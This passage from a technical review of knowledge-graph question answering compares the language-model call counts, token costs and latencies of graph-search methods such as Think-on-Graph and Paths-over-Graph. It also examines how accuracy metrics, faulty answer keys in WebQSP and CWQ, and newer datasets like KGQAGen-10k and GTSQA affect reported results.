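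The hard questions were built by starting from a known answer and gradually hiding the names that lead to it. One example begins with the race held at the Circuit de Monaco during the 1986 Formula One season. The first change replaces "Circuit de Monaco" with two conditions, that the place is a street circuit and that it is used for auto racing. Wikidata has 149 street circuits and 16,593 entities linked to auto racing, so neither condition alone identifies Monaco.

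After each change, a program checks that only one entity in the graph fits the whole description. It also checks that removing any of the new conditions would let in at least one other entity, so that every clue is necessary. After nine changes, the Monaco question mentions a Belgian province, a driver from the same motorsport discipline as Jos Verstappen, and an award that Jackie Stewart once won, then asks how many laps the race had. The expected answer is 78.

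These checks apply only to what Wikidata contains. The 1986 season also had races on street circuits in Detroit and Adelaide, so the description actually fits more than one race. Someone who knows the sport could give a reasonable answer that the test would count as wrong.

The test had 50 questions of this kind and 50 simpler ones that name an entity and ask for one fact about it. Models could use 13 functions, for example to search for an entity, list its links or count them. In the standard setup, the model called one function at a time and the result went into its prompt. In the other setup, the model wrote short Python programs that called the functions, kept the results in variables and printed only selected output for the model to read. The model could also send specific text to a separate model call for interpretation.

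| Model and setup | Simple questions (of 50) | Hard questions (of 50) | Total | Graph calls per hard question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna, results in prompt | 40 | 9 | 49 | 13 |
| gpt-6-luna, results in program memory | 42 | 19 | 61 | 15,575 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, results in prompt | 40 | 20 | 60 | 45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, results in program memory | 46 | 28 | 74 | 620 |

The last column helps explain the improvement. A model that calls one function at a time needs at least 149 calls to check all 149 street circuits, and every result makes its prompt longer. A program can check them all in a loop of a few lines and print only the circuits that fit. For gpt-6-luna, an OpenAI model, the number of graph calls rose more than a thousandfold, while the typical number of tokens per hard question rose only from about 66,000 to 75,000.

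The additional calls helped the models get further along the chain of clues. With results in program memory, gpt-6-luna reached the right entity on 35 of the 50 hard questions, compared with 17 in the standard setup. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that ran on a single graphics processor, reached it on 39, compared with 27. Models that reached the right entity answered correctly about equally often in both setups.

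Program memory may not account for all of the gain. Chenene and colleagues did not limit the two setups to the same number of graph calls, so the gain could come from searching more rather than from storing the results elsewhere. They also did not test the setup without the separate model calls. Eight of Qwen3.8-27B's standard runs on hard questions ended with an empty reply, which could explain part of its gain.

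The researchers also published records of 10,235 successful searches so that others can train models on them. They gave the model clues during these searches, so the records contain fewer wrong turns than records of unaided searches would. They have not yet trained a model on these records.

None of the 13 functions could run a SPARQL query. The researchers used SPARQL to check that each hard question described only one entity, so a single correct query could have found it. Much of what the Python programs did in thousands of calls was probably joins that a database can do in one query. Giving the same models a function like GRASP's for running queries would show whether they can write long queries correctly, or whether many small lookups are more reliable.

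## What does each method cost, and what lowers the cost?

KAPING and SubgraphRAG call the language model once per question, to write the answer. When the model explores the graph itself, a question may take more than twenty calls. Each call adds to the waiting time, and commercial providers charge for the tokens the model reads and writes, so researchers often report cost as the number of calls. However, some calls are much longer than others, and the count leaves out the graph database's work.

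### How many calls does Think-on-Graph make?

Think-on-Graph keeps up to *N* paths and follows them for up to *D* hops. At each hop, it makes:

- up to *N* calls to score relations, one for each path
- up to *N* calls to score entities, again one for each path
- one call to judge whether the paths are enough to answer the question

That is 2*N* + 1 calls per hop, or 2*ND* + *D* over *D* hops. The model writes the answer in one more call, so the maximum is 2*ND* + *D* + 1. With the standard settings of *N* = 3 and *D* = 3, the maximum is 18 + 3 + 1 = 22 calls. The number of relations around an entity doesn't change the number of calls, because the program puts them all in one prompt.

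Most searches stop early because the model classifies the retrieved facts as sufficient. Sun and colleagues measured averages of 14.3 calls on CWQ, 11.2 on WebQSP and 8.7 on SimpleQuestions. Every SimpleQuestions answer is one hop away, and a search that stops after one hop needs at most eight calls, so some of those searches went further than necessary.

The formula is approximate. It leaves out the call that identifies the topic entities, although most tests supply these. It also overcounts the calls for a question with a single topic entity, because the first hop then has only one list of relations to score. The maximum for such a question is 20 calls.

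The calls within one scoring step don't depend on each other, so a program could send them at the same time. The model would then need at most ten rounds of calls, three for each hop and one for the answer. This would reduce the waiting time but not the cost.

### Cheaper ways to prune

Pruning accounts for 18 of the 22 calls, so it offers the most room for reducing the number of calls. The table compares several versions of Think-on-Graph, run with ChatGPT on samples of 1,000 questions from each set. Two versions use a small program for pruning, either SentenceBERT, which compares embeddings, or BM25, which matches words in a relation or entity with words in the question.

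| Version | Formula | Maximum calls | CWQ accuracy | WebQSP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2*ND* + *D* + 1 | 22 | 58.8 | 76.2 |
| Relations only | *ND* + *D* + 1 | 13 | 59.2 | 75.1 |
| Standard, batched | 2*D* + *D* + 1 | 10 | not reported | not reported |
| Relations only, batched | *D* + *D* + 1 | 7 | not reported | not reported |
| Pruning by SentenceBERT | *D* + 1 | 4 | 51.7 | 66.3 |
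| Pruning by BM25 | *D* + 1 | 4 | 51.4 | 58.7 |
| No graph | 1 | 1 | 37.6 | 62.0 |

The relation-only variant, which picks entities at random, saves up to nine calls and loses almost no accuracy on these two sets. But on SimpleQuestions it scored 45.4%, compared with 53.6% for the standard version.

Batching puts the candidates from all the paths into one prompt, so the model scores them together. It should also save tokens, because the program sends the instructions and examples once instead of three times. But the model has to compare a longer list, and Sun and colleagues don't report accuracy for this version.

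Replacing the model with SentenceBERT saves the most calls. On CWQ, this version keeps two thirds of the gain from the graph with at most 3 additional calls instead of 21, so it may be worth using for complex questions. It keeps less than a third of the gain on WebQSP. BM25 does worse there than using no graph, probably because people's questions often don't use the same words as Freebase's relations.

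A wider search doesn't require more calls to the large model when a small model does the pruning. Keeping five paths instead of three raised accuracy on WebQSP from 66.3% to 68.5%, which recovers less than a quarter of the accuracy lost by pruning with the small model. Sun and colleagues expect an even wider search to recover more.

### Tokens and money

Foresight-over-Graph uses a small neural network for most of the pruning, so it needs only one language model call to split the question and one more for each round of searching. Hong and colleagues compare its calls and tokens per question with those of two earlier systems.

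The last column below gives the token cost in dollars, assuming $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Real prices differ widely between models and change often, but output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens.

| Questions | System | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total as printed | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | Think-on-Graph | 15.9 | 6,031.2 | 987.7 | 7,018.9 | $10.97 |
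| WebQSP | "PoG" | 9.0 | 5,234.8 | 282.9 | 5,517.7 | $6.65 |
| WebQSP | Foresight-over-Graph | 2.3 | 1,837.3 | 248.9 | 2,086.2 | $3.08 |
| CWQ | Think-on-Graph | 22.6 | 8,182.9 | 1,486.4 | 9,669.4 | $15.61 |
| CWQ | "PoG" | 13.3 | 7,803.0 | 353.2 | 8,156.2 | $9.57 |
| CWQ | Foresight-over-Graph | 2.8 | 3,461.7 | 295.4 | 4,585.1 | $4.94 |

On CWQ, Foresight-over-Graph makes about an eighth as many calls as Think-on-Graph but costs about a third as much, because its calls are longer. They average about 1,240 input tokens, compared with about 360 for Think-on-Graph.

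"PoG" here means Plan-on-Graph (Chen and colleagues, 2024), not *Paths-over-Graph* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same abbreviation. The figures for Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph are identical to those Chen and colleagues published, so Hong and colleagues seem to have copied them rather than rerun the older systems. The comparison may therefore mix different language models and ways of counting.

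Two of the CWQ figures are also odd. Think-on-Graph's average of 22.6 calls is higher than the maximum of 22 for its standard settings. Even if the count includes the call for topic entities, nearly every search would have run to the end. Tan and colleagues measured a similar average of 21.3 on 1,000 CWQ questions, far above the 14.3 that Think-on-Graph's developers reported. The three teams' averages are much closer on GrailQA, between 10.1 and 11.1. Later versions of the software may search longer on hard questions, or the teams may count repeated calls differently.

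The other oddity is in the last row, where Foresight-over-Graph's input and output tokens add up to 3,757.1, 828 fewer than the printed total. If the missing tokens are input, the cost rises from $4.94 to $5.77 per 1,000 questions. If they are output, it rises to $9.08, almost as much as Plan-on-Graph. The WebQSP figures add up correctly and show a saving of more than half compared with Plan-on-Graph.

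Methods that select the facts before calling the model are cheaper still. SubgraphRAG's median CWQ prompt has 1,442 tokens of graph facts, which would cost about $1.44 per 1,000 questions at the same price, plus a little for the instructions, question and answer. GNN-RAG's 114 tokens would cost about 11 cents. But with GPT-4o-mini, Foresight-over-Graph's Hit on CWQ was about 20 points higher than SubgraphRAG's, so it may be worth its higher price where wrong answers have serious consequences.

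RTSoG, the tree-search system, probably needs the most calls. If each of its 18 or 24 rounds takes at least three calls, a full search takes more than 50.

All of these estimates are based on short answers. Many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and providers normally charge for that text as output. This would raise costs most for systems that make many calls.

### Why fewer calls can take longer

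Chen and colleagues found that Plan-on-Graph took 23.3 seconds per CWQ question, compared with 96.5 for Think-on-Graph. It made 59% as many calls but took only 24% as long, probably mainly because it wrote 76% fewer output tokens. A model can process its input largely in parallel, but it has to write its output one token at a time.

Paths-over-Graph does the opposite, making fewer calls but taking longer. It first collects everything within three hops of the question's topic entities and removes the parts that don't help connect those entities. Then it looks for paths that pass through all of them. SentenceBERT narrows these paths down to 80, and the language model selects the best three. If these aren't enough to answer the question, the program tries longer paths, then paths to answers that the model predicts, and finally the neighbours of entities it has already found.

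The table shows Tan and colleagues' comparison of different versions of this system with Think-on-Graph. In the version that narrows the paths in three steps, the model first compares only the beginnings of paths, so it can reject some without reading them in full.

| System | CWQ accuracy | CWQ calls | CWQ seconds | GrailQA accuracy | GrailQA calls | GrailQA seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
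| Think-on-Graph | 53.1 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 59.3 | 10.1 | 14.8 |
| Paths-over-Graph, standard | 81.4 | 9.1 | 118.9 | 92.7 | 6.5 | 21.4 |
| Paths-over-Graph, three steps | 79.8 | 8.8 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 6.1 | 15.0 |
| Paths-over-Graph, similarity only | 57.1 | 6.8 | 109.7 | 83.0 | 4.7 | 15.7 |

The standard version made 57% fewer calls on CWQ than Think-on-Graph but took 51% longer. Much of the extra time probably went into searching the graph. On average, about 3.5 million entities, or 4% of those in Freebase, were within three hops of a CWQ question's topic entities. Removing irrelevant parts left 1.6 million. The average for WebQSP was about 244,000 before this step.

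On CWQ, using only text similarity to choose the paths saved about two calls and nine seconds but lowered accuracy by 24 points. The three-step version saved 31 seconds and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

Tan and colleagues also report input tokens for the pruning step, but the figures are hard to interpret. For what appears to be the same setup on WebQSP, one table gives 617,448 tokens and another gives 297,359. Their ablation tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which accepts about 16,000 tokens at a time, so the average of 7.5 calls could have taken in only about 120,000 tokens, fewer than either table reports. The relative savings may still be informative. When the method compared the beginnings of paths first, the reported tokens on CWQ fell by about half.

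Adding a step can also reduce the total input for a search. When the model first summarised the selected paths, the reported input for CWQ fell by 21% and accuracy rose from 74.7% to 81.4%. Tan and colleagues suggest that shorter, clearer facts let the model finish the search earlier.

Times from different papers are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues measured 50.2 seconds per GrailQA question for Think-on-Graph, while Tan and colleagues measured 14.8 seconds with nearly the same number of calls. The speed of the language model, the database and the computer can evidently matter more than the method.

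### Planning first and ranking paths with vectors

When the language model first plans which relations to follow, as in Reasoning on Graphs, an ordinary program can do the whole search. In the simplest case, this takes one model call for the plan and one for the answer, no matter how many entities the search reaches. Planning first reduces the number of calls only if the plan is right.

*Encoder-Free Knowledge-Graph Reasoning with LLMs via Hyperdimensional Path Retrieval* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes PathHD, which calls a language model only once. A program chooses the plan without the model, by going through possible sequences of relation types. It then finds candidate paths in the graph and ranks them by how closely they match the plan. The language model receives only the best paths and writes an answer that names the ones it used.

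The ranking is cheap because no neural network has to process the paths. The program gives each relation a long random vector, made up of many small matrices, and never changes it. To get the vector for a path, it multiplies the matrices of its relations in order:

*v*(path) = *v*(*r*₁) × *v*(*r*₂) × … × *v*(*r*ₗ)

Multiplying matrices in a different order can give a different result. This lets the program distinguish a path that goes from a company to its founder and then to a company the founder runs from one that follows the same two relations in the opposite order. Diagonal matrices, which Liu and colleagues mention as one option, give the same product in either order, so a system that used only those would lose the distinction.

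The program compares each path's vector with the plan's vector using a version of cosine similarity. Long random vectors are almost always nearly at right angles, so an unrelated path usually scores close to zero. The probability that one scores at least *ε* or at most −*ε* by accident is no more than

2 × exp(−*c* × *d* × *ε*²)

where *d* is the length of the vectors and *c* is a constant. The exponential part shrinks quickly as the vectors get longer. For instance, if it is one in a thousand, doubling the length makes it one in a million. Even a very large number of candidate paths therefore requires only moderately longer vectors.

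Random vectors don't reflect what the relations mean, however. An encoder would give "married to" and "spouse" similar vectors, but their random vectors are as different as those of any other two relations. A high score therefore shows only that a path fits the plan, and if the plan is wrong, a wrong path can score high.

PathHD's first answer was correct for 86.2% of WebQSP questions and 71.5% of CWQ questions. A system that makes several calls scored 75.2% on CWQ. Liu and colleagues report that PathHD cuts the total time per question by 40–60% and needs between a fifth and a third of the graphics memory. They report that Think-on-Graph and two similar systems make three to eight calls, well below the averages that Think-on-Graph's developers measured. If the developers' figures are right, PathHD saves more calls than its paper suggests. The tests so far cover only questions based on Freebase.

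### Exploring only when necessary

RJE (retrieval, judgment and exploration) avoids long searches for easy questions. It first retrieves a few paths and has the language model judge whether they are enough. The model explores the graph further only if they are not. *RJE* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this substantially reduces calls and tokens compared with systems that always explore. Small components for ranking paths, splitting questions and guiding the exploration also let language models with only 3 or 8 billion parameters achieve competitive results without further training. Such models take much less computation to run, so using one could save more than reducing the number of calls.

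A system like this saves more calls when it can answer more questions at the first attempt. Suppose that retrieving, judging and answering take two calls, and exploring takes another ten. If the first paths are enough for 70% of questions, the average is 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5 calls per question. If they are enough for only 30%, the average is 9. The saving is therefore likely to be larger on a set like WebQSP than on CWQ.

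ProgRAG warns that the judgement can be wrong. Stopping too early saves calls but risks a wrong answer, while being too cautious leads to unnecessary exploration.

### Costs outside the language model

All these systems need a database that can answer their queries. Think-on-Graph runs two queries per entity, one to list its outgoing relations and one to list its incoming relations, then one query for each relation it follows. With three paths, it runs up to nine queries per hop, or 27 over three hops, not counting name lookups.

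In Patel-Schneider's tests of simple Wikidata queries, Blazegraph averaged 0.6 seconds per query, so 27 queries run one after another would take about 16 seconds. QLever averaged about a hundredth of a second, so the same 27 would take less than a third of a second. A faster database could therefore save as much time as several model calls take. Queries about entities with millions of links would take longer.

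Developers can avoid hosting a database by using Wikidata's public service, but it has a time limit and splits its data between two graphs. Freebase has no live service, so anyone repeating the usual tests has to load the old copy. Tan and colleagues ran theirs on a machine with 512 GB of memory but don't report how much of it the system needed.

Embeddings require more storage. If a system stores a vector of 1,000 numbers for each of Freebase's 88 million entities, at four bytes per number, the vectors take up 352 GB. For Wikidata's 123 million entries, the total is 492 GB. A system can save this space by calculating vectors only for the entities around each question, but then every question takes longer. PathHD uses much less space because it needs vectors only for relations, of which Freebase has about 20,000.

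Training a retriever takes relatively little computing time. Hong and colleagues trained the scorer in Foresight-over-Graph on a single NVIDIA RTX 5090, a graphics card that launched in 2025 at about $2,000, with five passes through the training questions for each question set. At the assumed token prices, Foresight-over-Graph saves about $10.70 per 1,000 CWQ questions compared with Think-on-Graph, so the savings would cover the card's price after about 190,000 questions, not counting electricity, maintenance and staff.

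Writing the training questions may cost more than the hardware. WebQSP has 3,098 training questions with answers and CWQ has 27,734, but a company with its own graph usually has to write them itself. At two minutes per question, a set the size of WebQSP's would take more than 100 hours. Methods that need no training, such as Think-on-Graph and PathHD, avoid this expense, which matters most for a graph that receives only a few questions a day.

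Keeping the facts current takes ongoing work. A system with its own copy of Wikidata has to regularly apply the volunteers' edits or reload the whole graph, and reloading is impractical with software that loads as slowly as Blazegraph. A system that also stores embeddings has to recalculate an entity's embedding whenever its name or description changes.

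## How are factual errors measured, and are the tests reliable?

Most scores so far give the share of questions a system answered correctly. That share depends on what the researchers count as correct and on whether their answer key is right. It also doesn't show how often a system makes a factual error, which means giving a wrong answer as true instead of declining to answer.

### Six scores for one response

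Suppose the question is "What are the official languages of Switzerland?" The answer key lists German, French, Italian and Romansh, and a system replies "English, German, French".

| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | whether the response contains at least one correct answer | 1 |
| Hits@1 | whether the first answer is correct | 0 |
| Exact match | whether the whole response matches the key | 0 |
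| Precision | the share of the system's answers that are correct | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Recall | the share of the correct answers that the system gave | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| F1 | precision and recall combined | 0.57 |

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either precision or recall is low. Hit is the most lenient score. For the *Poseidon* question, a list of eight band members that includes Fergie would count as a Hit but have an F1 of only 0.22.

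The choice of score can affect a reported result more than the choice of system. Li and colleagues scored SubgraphRAG's answers to the WebQSP questions in several ways, excluding questions whose answers were missing from the graph data. With GPT-4o-mini, Hit was 91.3%, Hits@1 was 87.4% and F1, averaged over questions, was 78.3. F1 fell to 58.4 when the researchers pooled the answers to all questions before calculating it, which gave more weight to questions with many answers.

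Researchers also use metric names inconsistently. Li and colleagues found that the Hits@1 scores reported for the systems they compared with SubgraphRAG were actually Hit scores. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mismatch between papers and their published code, including for Reasoning on Graphs and GNN-RAG. "Accuracy" means Hits@1 in *The Structure-Content Trade-off in Knowledge Graph Retrieval* (2025), but in *GRAIL* (2025) it means the share of answers that GPT-4 judged equivalent to the answer key.

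The answer key can also differ between papers that use the same benchmark. CWQ originally listed one answer per question. *Privacy-protected Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2025) added the missing answers by running each question's SPARQL query, so its scores are not directly comparable with Think-on-Graph's.

A program that compares text can also reject a correct answer because of its wording. For a WebQSP question about what the Australian dollar is called, the answer key lists only "AUD", so "Australian dollar" fails an exact comparison. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to review the answers that failed, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on FreeBaseQA, a set of trivia questions, from 90.4% to 95.7%. The review covers only failed answers, so it can raise a score but not lower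 it.

None of these scores can show whether a system reached a right answer through the wrong facts. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) gives the example of a question about the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild. The answer is "saint", but Gregory was a saint too, so a system that looked up Gregory instead of his grandchild would still get full marks.

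### Why accuracy is not an error rate

Suppose two systems each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. System A gives wrong answers to the other 40, while System B gives 10 wrong answers and declines to answer 30.

| | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Accuracy | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| System B | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 14% | 50 |

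Both systems have the same accuracy, but System A makes four times as many factual errors. The score in the last column adds one point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives none for declining, so it is clearly lower for System A.

This rule comes from CRAG, the question set that Sun and Chen used to test CacheRAG. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *CRAG*, reasoned that a false answer harms users' trust more than a missing one. In the full version, people grade each response:

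- perfect: 1 point
- acceptable, with minor errors that don't make it less useful: 0.5 points
- missing, such as "I don't know" or a request to clarify the question: 0 points
- incorrect: −1 point

The average grade is the system's truthfulness score. A cheaper automatic version merges the top two grades and scores each response 1, 0 or −1. A program first compares the response with the answer key, and if they don't match, two language models judge it. Yang and colleagues used two models because a model may favour its own answers.

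The scoring rule changes what a system should do when it is unsure. If its best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so it raises the expected score only when *p* is above 50%. If only accuracy counts, guessing never lowers the score. A one-point penalty may be too mild for some uses. In medicine, for example, four points might be more suitable, and guessing would then raise the expected score only when *p* is above 80%.

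Systems with different results can still get the same score. A system that answers 20 questions correctly and declines the other 80 gets the same 20 points as System A, so publishing all three counts is more informative.

Li and colleagues adapted CRAG's scoring rule to graphs. If the graph data don't contain the answer, a model gains one point for declining and loses one for answering, or 1.5 if its answer isn't among the retrieved triples. Of the 683 CWQ questions where this applied, Reasoning on Graphs declined none, while SubgraphRAG with Llama 3.1 8B declined 29%. Most papers on graph search don't count declined answers separately, so their accuracy figures give only an upper limit on the share of wrong answers.

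### An audit of the answer keys

Zhang and colleagues manually checked more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 question sets. Two people with experience in the field reviewed each pair independently, then discussed any disagreements. On average, they judged 57% of the pairs correct. The figure was 52% for WebQSP (100 pairs sampled) and 49.3% for CWQ (300 pairs), the two most popular sets, and 30% for GrailQA.

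The table shows some of the faults they found.

| Fault | Question | Answer in the key | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA? | 1984 | This is the year of his debut. |
| Outdated | Who is the president of Peru now? | Ollanta Humala | He left office in 2016. |
| Incomplete | Which heraldic supporters does the British coat of arms include? | Lion | The unicorn is missing. |
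| Unanswerable | What to do today in Atlanta with kids? | not given in the paper | The answer is a matter of opinion. |

Some test questions and answer keys have stranger faults. One CWQ question asks for the time zone of a place whose time zone is Central Western, but the key lists three forms of government. WebQSP's key for "What was the book written by Charles Darwin?" has 153 entries, including 59 duplicates.

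Correcting an answer key is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues give 1995 as the right answer to the question about Michael Jordan, but he came out of retirement again in 2001.

The samples are small. With 100 pairs, the margin of error for WebQSP is about 10 percentage points, so the true share of correct pairs could be between 42% and 62%. For CWQ, the margin is about 6 points. Most of the other sets had samples of only 60, which gives a margin of up to 13 points.

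The published figures also contain some small errors. The results for the individual sets average about 56%, not the reported 57%. The share of correct pairs in MetaQA, a set of film questions, is 20% in one place and 25% in another. FreeBaseQA's 98.67% can't be a share of 60 pairs, because 59 out of 60 is 98.33%. These errors don't change the overall conclusion, but the percentages are best read as rough estimates.

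What the auditors counted as incorrect matters more. They attribute WebQSP's low figure to inaccurate answers and poor questions, so the 48% of pairs they counted as incorrect probably include some with a true answer but a vague question. The share of plainly false answers may be much lower.

Other researchers support parts of the audit. Wang's (2026) master's thesis, *Enhancing Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Semantic Alignment*, reviewed logs from tests based on Freebase and found correct, current answers, including some about celebrity marriages and sports teams, that had been marked wrong because the answer key was out of date. Cattaneo and colleagues cite the audit's estimates as a reason to build a new question set. Neither repeated the audit.

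### How can a system score 94% when half the key is faulty?

RTSoG, the tree-search system, scored 94.3% on WebQSP, far above the 52% of pairs that passed the audit. It can score higher than 52% because the system and the answer key both get their facts from Freebase. If Freebase lists Humala as president of Peru, so does the key, and a system that retrieves his name is marked correct. An incomplete key often doesn't lower the score either, because one matching answer is enough for a Hit. A high score therefore shows that a system's answers agree with Freebase, but they may still be wrong.

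This probably exaggerates the benefit of grounding. A model that answers from memory may name Peru's current president and be marked wrong, while the same model with Freebase triples in its prompt may answer "Humala", a former president, and be marked correct. The test would record an improvement although the answer had become less accurate.

Errors in the answer key make small gains especially hard to interpret. A gain of two points on WebQSP means about 33 more correct answers out of 1,639. If 48% of the pairs are faulty, or about 790, a system could gain two points just by matching the key's answer on another 4% of the faulty pairs. A trained system might do this by learning patterns in the key, such as which of several possible answers it usually lists. Errors in the key can also hide progress, because a system gets no credit for an answer that is better than the key's.

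Even with a perfect answer key, chance gives a score of 90% on WebQSP a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Some researchers save money by testing on a sample of 1,000 questions, where a score of 70% has a margin of almost 3 points. Comparing two systems on the same questions reduces this uncertainty, but most papers copy older systems' scores and so can't compare answers question by question.

A lead of one or two points on WebQSP or CWQ is weak evidence that one method is better than another. Larger differences are stronger evidence. Think-on-Graph raised GPT-4's accuracy on CWQ by more than 23 points, and faulty labels are unlikely to explain all of that gain.

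### Why the tests are easier than real use

The new question sets by Zhou and colleagues and by Cattaneo and colleagues still supply the topic entities, as most older ones do. Cattaneo and colleagues say they want to test retrieval alone and treat entity linking as a separate problem. Supplying the entities is reasonable for comparing retrievers, but it overstates how well a complete system would work.

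The questions also fit the graph unusually well. Zhou and colleagues point out that the creators of WebQSP, CWQ and GrailQA kept only questions whose database query returned an answer. The full graph therefore contains an answer to every question, so a system gains little by learning when to decline. Chatbot users don't know what is in the graph and will often ask about things it lacks. CRAG is closer to this situation because more than half of its questions come from web content, and its graphs may or may not contain the answer. About 12% of its questions rest on a false premise, such as one about a Taylor Swift rap album that doesn't exist.

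A model may also be able to answer the questions without a graph. GPT-4o scored 90.4% on FreeBaseQA without one, so a graph could add less than 10 points. On Mintaka, Cattaneo and colleagues measured 79.1% for GPT-5-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, also without a graph. They add that the older question sets were probably in recent models' training data. A model could then have memorised the answer key, and its score would not show whether it had done so or had learned the facts from ordinary text.

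Zhou and colleagues found another sign of memorisation. The systems they tested did substantially better when entities had readable names rather than only codes. A system that relied only on the links in the graph should do about equally well either way.

The simplest precaution is to test the same model with and without the graph and report both scores. *Youtu-GraphRAG* (2025), which covers graphs built from documents, uses two test modes. In one, the model must decline to answer if the retrieved facts aren't sufficient. In the other, it may also answer from memory.

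### KGQAGen-10k: questions from a model, checked by a database

Zhang and colleagues also built a new set of questions, KGQAGen-10k, based on Wikidata as of spring 2025. They started with 16,000 entities from a list of important topics that Wikipedia's editors maintain. For each one:

1. A program collects about 15 neighbouring entities. For the Nobel Prize, these include Alfred Nobel, the Nobel Peace Prize and Norway.
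2. GPT-4.1 judges whether these facts are enough for a clear question that needs at least two hops. If not, it picks entities to explore further, preferring specific ones like Alfred Nobel to broad ones like Norway, and the program fetches more facts.
3. Once there is enough material, GPT-4.1 writes the question, the answers, a SPARQL query and the supporting subgraph, which is the small set of triples needed to justify the answers.
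4. The program runs the query on Wikidata. If the results match GPT-4.1's answers, the question is accepted. If not, GPT-4o-mini can revise the query up to three times before the program discards the question.

This produced 15,451 questions, of which 10,787 passed. Zhang and colleagues then checked 300 of them by hand, using the same procedure as in their audit, and found 289 (96.3%) correct.

The database check can confirm that a query returns certain answers, but not that it matches the English question, as the 11 faulty questions show. One of these questions asks for the artist behind a work about the transit of Mercury, but the listed answer is the painting, *Mercury Passing Before the Sun*, instead of the painter, Giacomo Balla. The query returned the painting, so the question passed. The check may also have been looser than described above, because the paper's appendix mentions only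 that the results had to overlap with the proposed answers.

Cattaneo and colleagues independently examined KGQAGen-10k and identified more serious problems. They found that 9.4% of the test questions contain the answer word for word. At that rate, a sample of 300 should include about 28 such questions, but Zhang and colleagues reported only two that revealed the answer. Their 96.3% figure therefore probably overstates the dataset's quality.

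The other problem affects systems that search the graph. For each question, KGQAGen-10k records only the entity from which the program started building it, not the entities the question mentions. Zhang and colleagues had the systems start their search from this entity, but it is one of the correct answers in 70.8% of the test questions. This makes the scores of graph-based systems on this set hard to trust.

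Some questions may also be easier than they look. The instructions for GPT-4.1 include an example question about which Nobel Peace Prize nominee founded the International Volapük Academy. If the graph lists only one founder, a single triple answers the question and the Nobel clue is unnecessary.

Cattaneo and colleagues at the chip company Graphcore designed their own question set, GTSQA, to avoid these faults. It has 32,099 questions that GPT-4.1 wrote from Wikidata facts, with 1,622 reserved for testing. It records every entity a question mentions, and each test question needs all of its clues. The researchers kept a test question only if GPT-4o-mini answered it correctly twice when given the supporting subgraph, which removed only 8 of 1,630 candidates. Without a graph, GPT-5-mini answered 31.4% of the test questions correctly, compared with 79.1% on Mintaka. The model can't have memorised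 GTSQA's answers because the dataset is newer, which may explain the lower score, but the questions may also be harder.

GTSQA leaves out questions that require counting or filtering, and it hasn't replaced the older sets. Zhang and colleagues list about 30 systems from 2022 to 2025 that researchers tested on WebQSP, CWQ or both. *Evolve on Graph* (October 2026) includes results on GTSQA but still uses WebQSP, CWQ and GrailQA.

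## Does grounding in a graph reduce factual errors?

A model usually answers more questions correctly when its prompt includes facts from a graph. It doesn't always answer fewer wrongly, because it also tends to decline fewer questions. The gain is largest when the model hasn't already learned the facts and the retriever finds the right ones.

### The same model with and without a graph

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the 1,079 test questions in KGQAGen-10k, a dataset they built from Wikidata. The model answered from memory, then with two systems that explore the graph, and finally with each question's supporting subgraph (the few triples that justify the answer). They also tested Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023. The table gives accuracy in percent, after GPT-4o-mini reviewed the answers that didn't match the key exactly.

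| Source of facts | GPT-4o | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 54.2 | 12.3 |
| Reasoning on Graphs | not tested | 27.3 |
| Think-on-Graph | 59.9 | not tested |
| Plan-on-Graph | 60.2 | not tested |
| Supporting subgraph | 84.9 | 73.8 |

The last row is an upper bound on what better retrieval could achieve with these models. The supporting triples contain what the question requires and almost nothing that could distract the model, because GPT-4.1 picked them while writing the question and already had the answer. A real retriever has to find them without having the answer.

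Giving GPT-4o the supporting triples raised its accuracy by 30.7 points. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph raised it by about 6 points, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that retrieval is a major bottleneck. The results for Llama 2 7B support this. Although it is a far weaker model, it did better with the right triples than GPT-4.1 did from memory (57.0%).

Even when given the supporting triples, GPT-4o fell 15 points short of a perfect score. Its first answer was correct for 92.2% of the questions, so some of the shortfall probably comes from incomplete lists of answers. Faulty questions may account for a few more points.

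The graph systems' scores are less certain because these systems often started their search from a correct answer. This flaw doesn't affect the gap between answering from memory and answering with the supporting subgraph.

In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) made a similar comparison with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each of 125 Wikidata questions, a program used the correct SPARQL query to collect 50 triples, so this test also leaves out the difficulty of retrieval. The models could also use their own knowledge. Their average word-level F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.299 without triples to 0.627 with them.

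The results on the 43 questions from QALD-10 seem to contradict this. The models scored 0.427 without the graph and 0.270 with it, partly because the triples contained the answer to only 16 of the questions.

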